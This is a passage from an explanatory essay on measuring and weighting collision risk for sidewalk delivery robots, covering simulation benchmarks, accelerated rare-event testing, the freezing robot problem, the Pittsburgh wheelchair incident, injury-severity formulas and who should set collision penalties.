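Han and Zhu's planner, RCSP, had no collisions on 60 simulated trips, but a robot that hits someone on one trip in 20 could have done the same. Likewise, the 4,000 successful crossings of the junction in Tallinn could have happened even if the accident rate was one in 1,300 crossings.

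A robot that is safe enough can still fail such a test. Suppose a city requires 30,000 trips without a collision, to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. A robot that hits someone on one trip in 30,000 has a third of the allowed rate, but only a 37 per cent chance of passing. To pass nine times out of ten, it would need a rate of about 1 in 285,000. If the city allowed one collision, the upper limit on the rate would rise to about 4.7/n, so the test would have to last 47,000 trips.

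The rule also assumes that the trips are independent and resemble the ones the robot will make later. Thirty thousand trips along quiet suburban pavements provide little evidence about the risk on a crowded shopping street. If engineers retrain the policy halfway through, the earlier trips are evidence only about the old policy, and the new one may no longer avoid a danger that the old one did.

### What a few hundred simulated trips can show

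A simulator can run 30,000 trips without endangering anyone, yet published tests often use only a few hundred. Researchers can manage with so few because their robots collide often. Li and colleagues' robot hit someone on 2.2 per cent of 1,250 trips in familiar crowds, and the *DiffCVaR* robot did so on 2.6 per cent of 500. If Starship's robots hit people on 2.2 per cent of trips, their 11 million deliveries would have included about 240,000 collisions, which people would almost certainly have noticed. The simulated rates are presumably higher because the crowds are much harder to get through than an ordinary pavement.

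Tests in crowds that are hard to navigate are useful for comparing methods. If two robots collide on 2 and 4 per cent of trips, 1,000 trips each will produce about 20 and 40 collisions, which is usually enough to show which robot collides less often. At rates of 2 and 4 in 10,000, both robots would probably finish the same number of trips without a collision. But a ranking from these tests applies only to the dangers they include, and a robot that weaves well through a dense crowd may still drive too fast past a blind doorway.

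Alyassi and colleagues compared hand-designed and learned navigation methods in six kinds of simulated scene. Both types did about equally well in corridors, but the learned methods had fewer collisions in doorways. A cloned policy performed well in open spaces but poorly in narrow ones. An average over all the scenes would hide these differences.

An average across scenes can hide large differences in risk. In an invented example, one robot collides on 12 per cent of trips through doorways and never in the other five scenes, while a second collides on 2 per cent of trips in every scene. Both average 2 per cent if each scene counts equally, but the first would be far more dangerous on a street lined with shops. Alyassi and colleagues also drew crowd densities and distances evenly from a range, which makes the test varied but doesn't match how often a robot would meet each density on a particular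 street. Researchers could report each scene separately, or add the CVaR for the worst 5 per cent of trips.

### When the pedestrians start to move

A test can even rank robots in the wrong order if its pedestrians are too easy to avoid. In *DPed-VLN*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a four-legged robot that follows written directions through indoor spaces with people in them. They tested each navigation system with the pedestrians frozen in place, then with the same pedestrians walking according to ORCA, the avoidance rule that Pohland and colleagues also used. The full test set has 921 trips.

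Dai and colleagues tested two existing systems, NaVILA and StreamVLN, without extra training. Both are built on models that process images and language. They also trained two versions of their own system, DPet, one by behaviour cloning and one by reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of trips on which the robot touched a pedestrian at least once and the percentage on which it reached its goal.

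| System | Collisions, people still | Collisions, people moving | Reached goal, people still | Reached goal, people moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaVILA | 2.11 | 40.17 | 23.02 | 21.61 |
| StreamVLN | 4.22 | 37.24 | 15.17 | 15.74 |
| DPet, cloned | 1.45 | 28.23 | 35.82 | 22.69 |
| DPet, reinforcement learning | 1.02 | 42.45 | 39.44 | 37.13 |

The reinforcement-learning version had the fewest collisions when people stood still and the most when they moved. Anyone who chose a robot by its collisions with stationary people would have picked the one that hit moving people most often. Its success rate fell by only 2.3 percentage points, so checking that rate would have revealed little of the problem.

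Average distance would have been just as misleading. With moving pedestrians, this robot stayed at least half a metre from everyone 92.5 per cent of the time, but it hit somebody on 42 per cent of trips. The distance measure counts every moment equally, including those with nobody nearby, so a brief collision barely changes it.

The collision rates are also hard to compare because a robot that gets stuck early may meet fewer people. A version of DPet trained only among stationary people collided on 31.9 per cent of trips among moving people. It collided less often than the version in the table, but it reached its goal on only 27.7 per cent of trips. A rate per encounter or per metre travelled would show whether it avoided people better or just met fewer of them.

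A tester also can't judge the robot from its reward function, because a penalty for collisions evidently doesn't guarantee fewer of them. In another comparison, Dai and colleagues removed the penalty for hitting people and entering their personal space. Collisions fell from 36.7 to 30.3 per cent of trips, while the success rate dropped by about two percentage points. It isn't clear why collisions fell.

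### Who steps aside?

Whether a robot's mistake becomes a collision often depends on the pedestrian. Suppose a robot fails to react to someone in its path on one trip in 1,000. If simulated pedestrians ignore the robot, it hits someone on each of those trips. If they step aside in 99 per cent of these cases, the collision rate falls to one trip in 100,000. In a test with a limit of one in 10,000, the same robot would pass only if the simulated pedestrians stepped aside.

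In some simulators, the crowd ignores the robot, while in others it treats the robot as another person or adds random movement. Alyassi and colleagues, who describe these approaches, think none of them fully represents how people respond to robots, which depends on the robot's size, shape and way of moving. People may step around a knee-high delivery robot but stop and wait for one as tall as they are.

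Pedestrians who ignore the robot give it no help in a test, but people who react to it can be even harder to avoid. A child may run up to touch the robot, and an adult trying to get out of the way may dodge to the same side as the robot. Pohland and colleagues' random walkers sometimes move in similarly awkward ways, but how often depends on a setting the researchers chose.

Recordings of real people avoid some of this guesswork. Alyassi and colleagues base one of their scenes on two public datasets, ETH and UCY, which contain 25 and 16 minutes of footage. People in such footage walk naturally, but if a simulator only replays their paths, they can't react to the simulated robot. Forty-one minutes is also too short to show how often a child runs out of a doorway. Alyassi and colleagues call for recordings at least as long as the ATC dataset, which covers 92 days in a shopping mall.

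### Accelerated testing

Testers need far fewer trips if they stage the danger. Suppose again that a child runs out of a doorway on one trip in 1,000. A tester could send a child-sized dummy out in front of the robot 30 times. If the robot stops every time, the rule of three puts its failure rate in such encounters below about one in ten. Since only one trip in 1,000 involves such an encounter, the robot would hit a running child on fewer than about one trip in 10,000. Showing the same through ordinary driving would take about 30,000 trips without such a collision. But the 30 trials provide no evidence about cyclists or any other danger the tester didn't stage.

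Accelerated testing automates this idea in simulation. An algorithm controls the people or vehicles around the robot, searches for behaviour that leads to a collision, and then uses importance sampling to correct for having looked for trouble. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, call their version Accelerated Policy Evaluation. At each step, it changes the probability of an event roughly according to

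new probability = real probability × danger after the event / danger before it,

where the danger is the chance that the trip will end in a collision.

In the doorway example, suppose the robot hits one in ten of the children who run out, and never hits anyone else. The danger at the start of the trip is 1 in 10,000, and once a child runs out it is 1 in 10. The new probability that a child runs out is therefore

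0.001 × 0.1 / 0.0001 = 1,

so a child runs out on every simulated trip. If the collision then depends on the child's speed, the algorithm also picks only the speeds that lead to one. Every simulated trip now ends in a collision with a weight of 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, which is the true collision rate. A single trip would be enough to measure it.

This perfect version requires the tester to know the danger in advance, which is what the test is meant to measure. The algorithm therefore starts with a rough estimate of the danger in each situation and improves it after every step, while adjusting how the surrounding people or vehicles behave.

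In their hardest test, Xu and colleagues simulated a car turning left across the path of a car that the algorithm controlled. Under normal conditions, 1.7 runs in a million ended in a crash. The method settled on an estimate after about 1,000 runs. Using the exact formula behind the rule of three, they calculate that ordinary sampling might take 1,762,193 runs. That many runs would give only a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one crash, so a precise estimate would take far more.

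The method's estimate wasn't precise either. Over five repetitions, it averaged about 2.8 crashes per million runs with a standard deviation of 2.9, which is larger than the true rate. The car under test also drove at a constant speed whatever the other car did, which makes it much simpler than a robot that reacts to people. In another test, with a simulated lunar lander that failed about 1.3 times in 1,000, ordinary sampling had a smaller error than the method did.

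Corso and colleagues obtained more accurate results on a simpler task. Their controller had to keep a pendulum upright while random pushes disturbed it, and it failed about twice in 100,000 runs. They allowed each method 50,000 runs and repeated the experiment ten times. In the version with a fixed set of possible pushes, the best accelerated method's estimates were off by an average of 11 per cent of the true failure rate, compared with 99 per cent for ordinary sampling. Ordinary sampling would need roughly two million runs, about 40 times as many, to be as accurate.

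Neither paper tested a robot among pedestrians, and a crowd would make the search much harder. In initial experiments by Corso and colleagues, both of their algorithms failed when they had to control many things at once. An algorithm that chooses the speed and direction of 20 pedestrians has to pick 40 numbers at every step.

### When the search misses a danger

An accelerated test can also find many failures and still underestimate how often they happen. The pendulum could fall left or right. In the version with continuously varying pushes, Corso and colleagues' best method found only one of these directions when it could learn just one pattern of pushes. Its estimates were about half the true rate but hardly varied between repetitions, so a tester who judged them by their consistency would have trusted them. Letting the algorithm learn two patterns almost removed the error, but the researchers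 knew there were two directions to find, and nobody has a complete list of the ways a robot can hit a pedestrian.

Xu and colleagues found a more extreme case in their left-turn test. An older search method produced crashes even more often than theirs, but its estimates of the true crash rate were practically zero, again with almost no variation. They suspect the older method had concentrated on only some of the ways to crash.

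*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that a search that misses some failures can underestimate the failure rate without any warning in the results. Its example uses a single random quantity that follows a bell curve and causes a failure if it is very high or very low. Suppose failures begin four standard deviations above the average and three below it. The true failure rate is about 1 in 720, and nearly all failures are on the low side. A search that finds only the high side will report about 1 in 32,000. More runs will usually bring the estimate closer to this wrong number, because the search almost never produces a failure on the low side.

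Arief and colleagues instead calculate an upper limit on the collision risk. They train a neural network to recognize dangerous situations and set its threshold so that it may classify a safe situation as dangerous but never a dangerous one as safe. This works only if a dangerous situation stays dangerous when any of the measured factors increases. Encounters with pedestrians often don't meet that condition. For example, a child who would otherwise be hit may get past the robot in time by running a little faster.

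### What the tester has to take on trust

Even if a search finds every kind of collision, the risk estimate still depends on a model of how people behave. Corso and colleagues describe an earlier test of a self-driving car in which an algorithm controlled a pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. Experts supplied the normal probabilities of these movements and errors. If those probabilities were wrong, the estimated risk was wrong too, and more simulated runs would have made the estimate more precise without correcting it.

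Testers can check part of the model on a real street before anyone gets hurt. A camera can count how often children run out of doorways. If this happens once in every 1,000 passes by a doorway, 100,000 passes would give a reasonable estimate of the rate. Testers can also compare the robot's behaviour on the street with the simulation's predictions. If the simulation predicts ten emergency stops in 10,000 trips and the robot makes 100, something in the model is wrong. Agreement on emergency stops would be reassuring, but it wouldn't show that the model is right about the much rarer cases in which the robot fails to stop.

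### What researchers should report

Current guidelines cover much more than collisions. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) lists safety as one of eight principles, along with comfort, politeness and legibility (people can tell what the robot is about to do). It also proposes a common framework of measures to make results from different simulators, robots and datasets easier to compare.

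Alyassi and colleagues attribute two useful measures to the guidelines. The first is the shortest time to a projected collision with a person, which can reveal a dangerous approach even if the robot hits nobody. The second records when a robot makes no progress towards its goal for a set period, which exposes a robot that avoids collisions by standing still.

A low collision rate would be easier to judge if researchers also reported the number of trips and encounters behind it, the highest rate consistent with those data, and the results for each type of scene. They should say whether the simulated people avoid the robot, and repeat the test with simulated people who don't. If a robot ranks first only when everyone steps aside for it, a city should know that before allowing it near people who may be unable to do so, such as some wheelchair users.

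Companies with large fleets could provide better evidence than any of these simulations. If one delivery in 10,000 ended in a collision, Starship's 11 million deliveries would have included about 1,100, enough to measure the rate with a typical error of about 3 per cent. That rate would be an average over many software versions and streets, so a city would also need the counts for the current version and for streets like its own. Starship could work these out if it recorded every contact, including those nobody complained about.

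## How much weight should a collision get?

Even if Starship published an exact collision rate, a city would still have to decide how much delay to accept for fewer collisions. A very large penalty for collisions is a risky choice because a delivery robot on a busy street will then usually stand still, possibly in somebody's way. Suppose the robot gains 1 point for moving on and loses a million for a collision. It will move only if it estimates the chance of a collision at less than one in a million, and on a busy street it can rarely be that sure.

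### The freezing robot problem

Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this behaviour in 2010 as the freezing robot problem. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), Trautman defines it as occurring when a robot's surroundings are so complex that its planner classifies every way forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres, although a usable path typically exists.

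Uncertain predictions are the obvious explanation. Suppose a robot on a pavement three metres wide can predict a pedestrian's sideways speed only to within half a metre per second. After one second, the pedestrian could be up to half a metre to either side of the predicted position. After three seconds, they could be up to 1.5 metres to either side, so one person seems to block the whole pavement. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this an uncertainty explosion.

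Trautman argues that robots would freeze even with perfect predictions of each person's path, so uncertainty is not the real cause. If a family walks towards the robot four abreast, a planner that treats their paths as fixed finds no gap, even though the family would probably make room. Trautman's method therefore predicts the paths of the robot and the people together, so that they bend around one another.

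He tested it in a crowded dining hall at the California Institute of Technology, in a study with 488 runs. At crowd densities of nearly one person per square metre, the method did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. That planner was cautious, but evasive manoeuvres can be dangerous too. In one run, a robot that didn't expect people to make room hit a wall while trying to get out of their way.

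A robot that freezes may therefore have a sensible collision penalty but poor estimates of the risk. Lowering the penalty would get it moving, but would also make it take more risks in situations where its estimates are right. Predicting that people will cooperate avoids this problem, but relies on them stepping aside, and some can't. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) instead steers the robot away from areas where it is likely to freeze or obstruct people, and reports over 80 per cent less freezing in challenging scenes.

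### Whom a stopped robot harms

On 21 October 2019, Emily Ackerman was crossing Forbes Avenue in Pittsburgh in her power wheelchair, and a Starship robot was standing on the dropped kerb she needed. The walk signal was ending and the robot didn't move. According to *Accessibility and The Crowded Sidewalk* (Bennett, Ackerman and colleagues, 2021), she forced her chair up the kerb beside the robot, which was painful and could have left her stuck in the road. The Spoon's *Starship's Robots Pulled From University of Pittsburgh After Accessibility Incident* reports that another wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, said a Starship robot had blocked her on a pavement earlier that month.

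The University of Pittsburgh paused its tests, and Bennett and colleagues report that the robots were back four days later. Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* reports that Starship had changed its software.

It is unclear whether the robot stayed on the kerb to avoid a collision. The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019) describes the robots as waiting there to cross the road. Robots can also block a pavement for reasons unrelated to caution. Several did so in Chicago after what their operator called a deployment error, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Ackerman's case shows that a stopped robot can endanger someone, whatever made it stop.

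There was no collision on Forbes Avenue, so a collision count would not include the incident. A reward function that deducts points only for collisions and lost time would count the delay to the delivery but not the danger to Ackerman. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) quotes a general warning that an objective covering one aspect of the environment may implicitly give no weight to the others. Engineers could add a penalty for stopping on dropped kerbs, but only if they recognised the hazard.

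### A robot that seldom waits

Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2027), in *TASC*, trained a service robot that had the opposite fault. The robot had 20 seconds to cross a simulated room of 10 by 10 metres, with a top speed of 1 metre per second and no reverse gear. It gained 50 points for arriving and lost 50 for hitting a person or a wall or running out of time. It also earned small rewards for moving forwards. The table gives the results of 10,000 test trips for each crowd size.

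| Pedestrians | Reached goal | Hit a pedestrian | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93.4% | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| 7 | 89.2% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 78.8% | 17.4% | 0.4% |

Malmir and colleagues think the same causes most plausibly explain both the low timeout rate and the high collision rate. The robot earned points for moving forwards and lost the same number for a timeout as for a collision, so it had little reason to wait.

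The equal penalties may matter less than they seem. Training discounts rewards and penalties by 0.5 per cent per step, and the robot takes 60 steps a second, so a timeout penalty ten seconds away counts for only about 2.5 points. But each second of delay also reduces the value of reaching the goal by 26 per cent. Considering only the 50-point rewards and penalties, a robot three seconds from its goal would score higher on average by accepting a 7 per cent chance of an immediate collision than by waiting one second and then proceeding safely.

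The simulated pedestrians also gave the robot little reason to wait, because they steered around it but didn't slow down for it. In simulations with ten pedestrians, the person was approaching faster than the robot in 78 per cent of collisions, and the robot was moving at less than 0.2 metres per second in 38 per cent. When Malmir and colleagues made the robot stop whenever a collision seemed less than half a second away, they prevented only 6 to 15 per cent of collisions. Stopping two seconds ahead raised the collision rate with ten pedestrians to 30.9 per cent, because people walked into the stationary robot. Among real people, however, Malmir and colleagues expect a temporary stop to be the safer failure.

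Malmir and colleagues conclude that the robot needs more realistic pedestrians and an explicit constraint, such as a limit on collisions or a barrier function, rather than a different reward weight. To support this, they compare their policy with a second one, trained with the same reward function but always with seven pedestrians. With ten pedestrians, the second policy hit someone on 15.4 per cent of trips, compared with 17.4 per cent for the first, and timed out more often. The same weight can evidently lead to different collision rates, although they trained the second policy only once. Engineers who set a weight therefore find out only afterwards how many collisions it allows. Malmir and colleagues haven't yet tested an explicit limit on their robot.

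### Grades of severity

This robot loses the same 50 points whether somebody brushes against it while it is almost stationary or it drives into them at full speed, though the injuries can differ. For *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) drove a mobility robot into crash-test dummies of a man and a small child. At 3.1 metres per second, the child had a 32 per cent chance of a serious chest injury from a 60-kilogram robot and a 51 per cent chance from a 133-kilogram one. At 1.5 metres per second or less, they found no significant risk of such an injury. The man's main risk was a broken shin, which had an 8 per cent chance of happening at 1 metre per second and a 33 per cent chance at 3.1.

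*Crowd against the machine* (2021), a benchmark for robots in simulated crowds, grades each collision by the energy it would absorb:

energy = ½ × μ × v², where μ = 1 / (1/m₁ + 1/m₂).

Here v is the speed at which the robot and the person approach each other, m₁ is the effective mass of the body part and m₂ is the mass of the robot. For a 13-kilogram lower leg and a 20-kilogram robot, μ is 7.9 kilograms, so a collision at 1 metre per second absorbs about 4 joules. Doubling the speed quadruples the energy, but tripling the robot's mass adds only 36 per cent, because μ cannot exceed the mass of the leg. This fits Paez-Granados and Billard's simulations, in which extra mass above 20 kilograms made little difference to head injuries.

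Grading collisions by severity can reverse the ranking of two robots. Suppose one robot brushes against ten people at 0.3 metres per second, while another hits one person at 3 metres per second. If every collision gets the same penalty, the second robot looks ten times better. But each gentle contact has a hundredth of the energy of the hard one, so by total energy the first robot is ten times better.

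Energy is only a rough guide to injury. When Paez-Granados and Billard raised the speed at which the robot hit the child dummy's head from 1 to 3.1 metres per second, the energy rose about tenfold, but a standard index of head injury rose from 10 to 549. The energy of the collision also doesn't account for injuries from a fall. In seven of 14 trials with the child dummy, and one of the three in which the adult male dummy fell, hitting the ground would probably have caused a serious head injury, and the robot's speed made little difference. Dummies can't catch themselves, so the trials don't show how often real people would fall. But a gentle push that knocks over an older pedestrian should get a larger penalty than one based on its energy alone.

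The formula also has to measure harm to the right person. *Risk-Aware Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Under Safety-Critical Scenarios* calculates the penalty for a crash from a constant, the obstacle's kinetic energy and the obstacle's speed relative to the car. The kinetic energy term is zero for a child standing still. This may be reasonable for estimating the danger to a driver, but it would be a poor way to protect pedestrians from a delivery robot. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) grades pedestrians' injuries as slight, severe or fatal, but it uses data from car crashes.

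### Contact limits for industrial robots

Factories already limit how hard a robot may touch someone. *ISO/TS 15066 Explained* describes a technical specification for robots that work beside people, under which accidental contact should not cause pain or injury. The specification's limits come from a University of Mainz study that measured the pressure at which 100 people began to feel pain on 29 areas of the body. IBF Solutions, a compliance firm, explains that the 2025 edition of a related standard, ISO 10218-2, also contains limits, and that engineers distinguish between a robot trapping a body part and only pushing it away.

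Such limits restrict the severity of a contact however unlikely it is, so nobody has to decide how much weight to give pain. But Paez-Granados and Billard consider the data and methods for industrial robots a poor fit for small mobile robots. Most of the crash tests involved robot arms and upper-body injuries in adult operators, whereas a pavement robot may hit a child in the chest or knock somebody over.

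They suggest a relative speed below 1.5 metres per second or a soft covering to keep the risk of injury from the impact below 5 per cent. Even at that speed, the man's shin had a 15 per cent chance of breaking in their tests. The speed limit would also be hard to keep on a pavement. If somebody walks towards the robot at 1.4 metres per second, the robot would have to slow to 0.1, almost a standstill. A soft covering doesn't slow the robot down, and in their simulations rubber-like materials lowered the head injury index by up to 93 per cent.

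### Is extra fear of rare harms a mistake?

Even with a good scale of injury severity, engineers have to decide whether a small chance of a grave injury should count for exactly its probability times its severity. Supporters of expected value think it should, provided the severity figure accurately reflects the harm. Others think people are right to be more averse to such risks than expected value implies.

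The best argument for expected value is that extra fear of small risks can lead to more injuries. Suppose a company can afford only one of two precautions against the same injury. The first removes a risk of 1 in 10,000, and the second lowers a risk of 1 per cent to 0.95 per cent. Over 10,000 encounters, the first prevents one injury on average and the second prevents five. But prospect theory, with Tversky and Kahneman's formula and estimates, predicts that people will prefer the first, which would leave four more people injured. They prefer it because removing the small risk lowers the weight they give it by 0.17 percentage points, while the second precaution lowers the weight of the larger risk by only 0.13.

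A defender of risk aversion can accept this and still object to trading injuries for convenience. Suppose engineers decide that a broken hip is as bad as a million lost seconds. By expected value, a fleet may then break one pedestrian's hip to deliver 200,000 meals five seconds earlier. Few customers would notice the five seconds, and the pedestrian didn't benefit from the deliveries or agree to the risk. The company can rely on the average because it makes millions of deliveries, but the pedestrian bears the whole injury. Someone who refuses this trade may understand the probabilities and still reject the idea that many tiny benefits to some people can justify a grave injury to another.

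Engineers can give more weight to injuries to people who never agreed to the risk without distorting any probabilities. They could count a broken hip as ten million seconds instead of one. Too much caution can also harm people who never agreed to it, as Ackerman found at the kerb. But a greater weight only raises the number of slightly earlier meals needed to justify a broken hip, so it won't satisfy someone who thinks no number could.

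Someone might want a robot to have an absolute duty not to injure anyone. *Absolutist AI* (2023) considers agents that put their duties first and use expected value only to break ties. Almost any movement near people carries some risk, so a delivery robot that followed this rule strictly would freeze. To avoid this, the paper proposes rounding the expected violation of a duty to the nearest multiple of some number n. If each collision counts as one violation and n is 1 in 10,000, a movement with a collision risk of 1 in 30,000 rounds to zero, and the robot can use expected value to decide whether to make it.

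But small risks add up. If a robot took a 1 in 30,000 risk of hitting somebody at each of the 600 decisions in a one-minute trip, it would hit somebody on about 2 per cent of trips, even though each risk had been rounded to zero. Rounding once per trip is better, but a fleet with a 1 in 30,000 risk per trip would still hit about 370 people in 11 million deliveries. Somebody has to choose n and decide whether it applies to a decision, a trip or a whole fleet, and these choices affect the robot's behaviour much as a collision penalty would.

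Expected value seems right for choices between injuries, because the alternative leaves more people hurt. The objection to it is much stronger when the choice is between injuries and convenience, and more accurate calculations won't resolve it. Researchers could at least find out how much of people's aversion comes from misjudging small probabilities, by describing the same risk both as 1 in 10,000 per trip and as the number of people it would injure in the city each year.

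### Who sets the weight?

Every method gives this decision to somebody, often without saying so.

| Method | Who sets the weight | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from demonstrations | The driver | The driver notices the danger and minds it as much as a pedestrian would |
| Preference learning | The raters | People who risk nothing judge like those in the robot's path |
| Hand-written reward | The engineers | A number that makes training work also reflects the harm |
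| Limit on collisions | Whoever chooses the limit | The collisions it counts are equally bad |
| Contact limits | A standards committee | Limits based on volunteers' pain protect everyone the robot might hit |

This table represents pedestrians only through volunteers in a pain study. The operator and the customer benefit from a faster robot, but most of the people it might hit are neither. Customers may be pedestrians too, but someone who orders a meal hasn't agreed to risks on behalf of everyone along the route.

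Courts can make the operator pay after a collision. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reports on the Arizona suit and the New Jersey cyclist's plans to sue. But if only one injured person in ten received compensation, a company that considered only its legal costs would give injuries a tenth of their proper weight. A lawsuit also does little for someone like Ackerman, who had no documented injury.

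Legislators can act earlier, but they may leave the question to others. Pennsylvania passed a law in 2020 that allows delivery robots of up to 550 pounds and classifies them as pedestrians. Bennett and colleagues describe a hearing at which a representative raised Ackerman's experience and was told that the state hoped local authorities would ask companies for adequate plans to keep accessible areas clear. According to Bennett and colleagues, those authorities could not override the state's policy.

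Chicago's pilot programme for delivery robots will end in May 2027 unless the city council acts. In The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*, alderman Daniel La Spata asks what residents gain from the robots and says that survey respondents in his ward overwhelmingly opposed expanding them. Residents can therefore influence whether the robots stay, but not how much a robot should delay its delivery to avoid hitting someone.

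A regulator could give pedestrians more say by consulting them, including wheelchair users, before setting separate limits for minor contacts, serious injuries and blocked dropped kerbs. Engineers could then use any penalties that kept the robot within those limits, and the public could debate how many serious injuries, such as broken hips, are acceptable each year.
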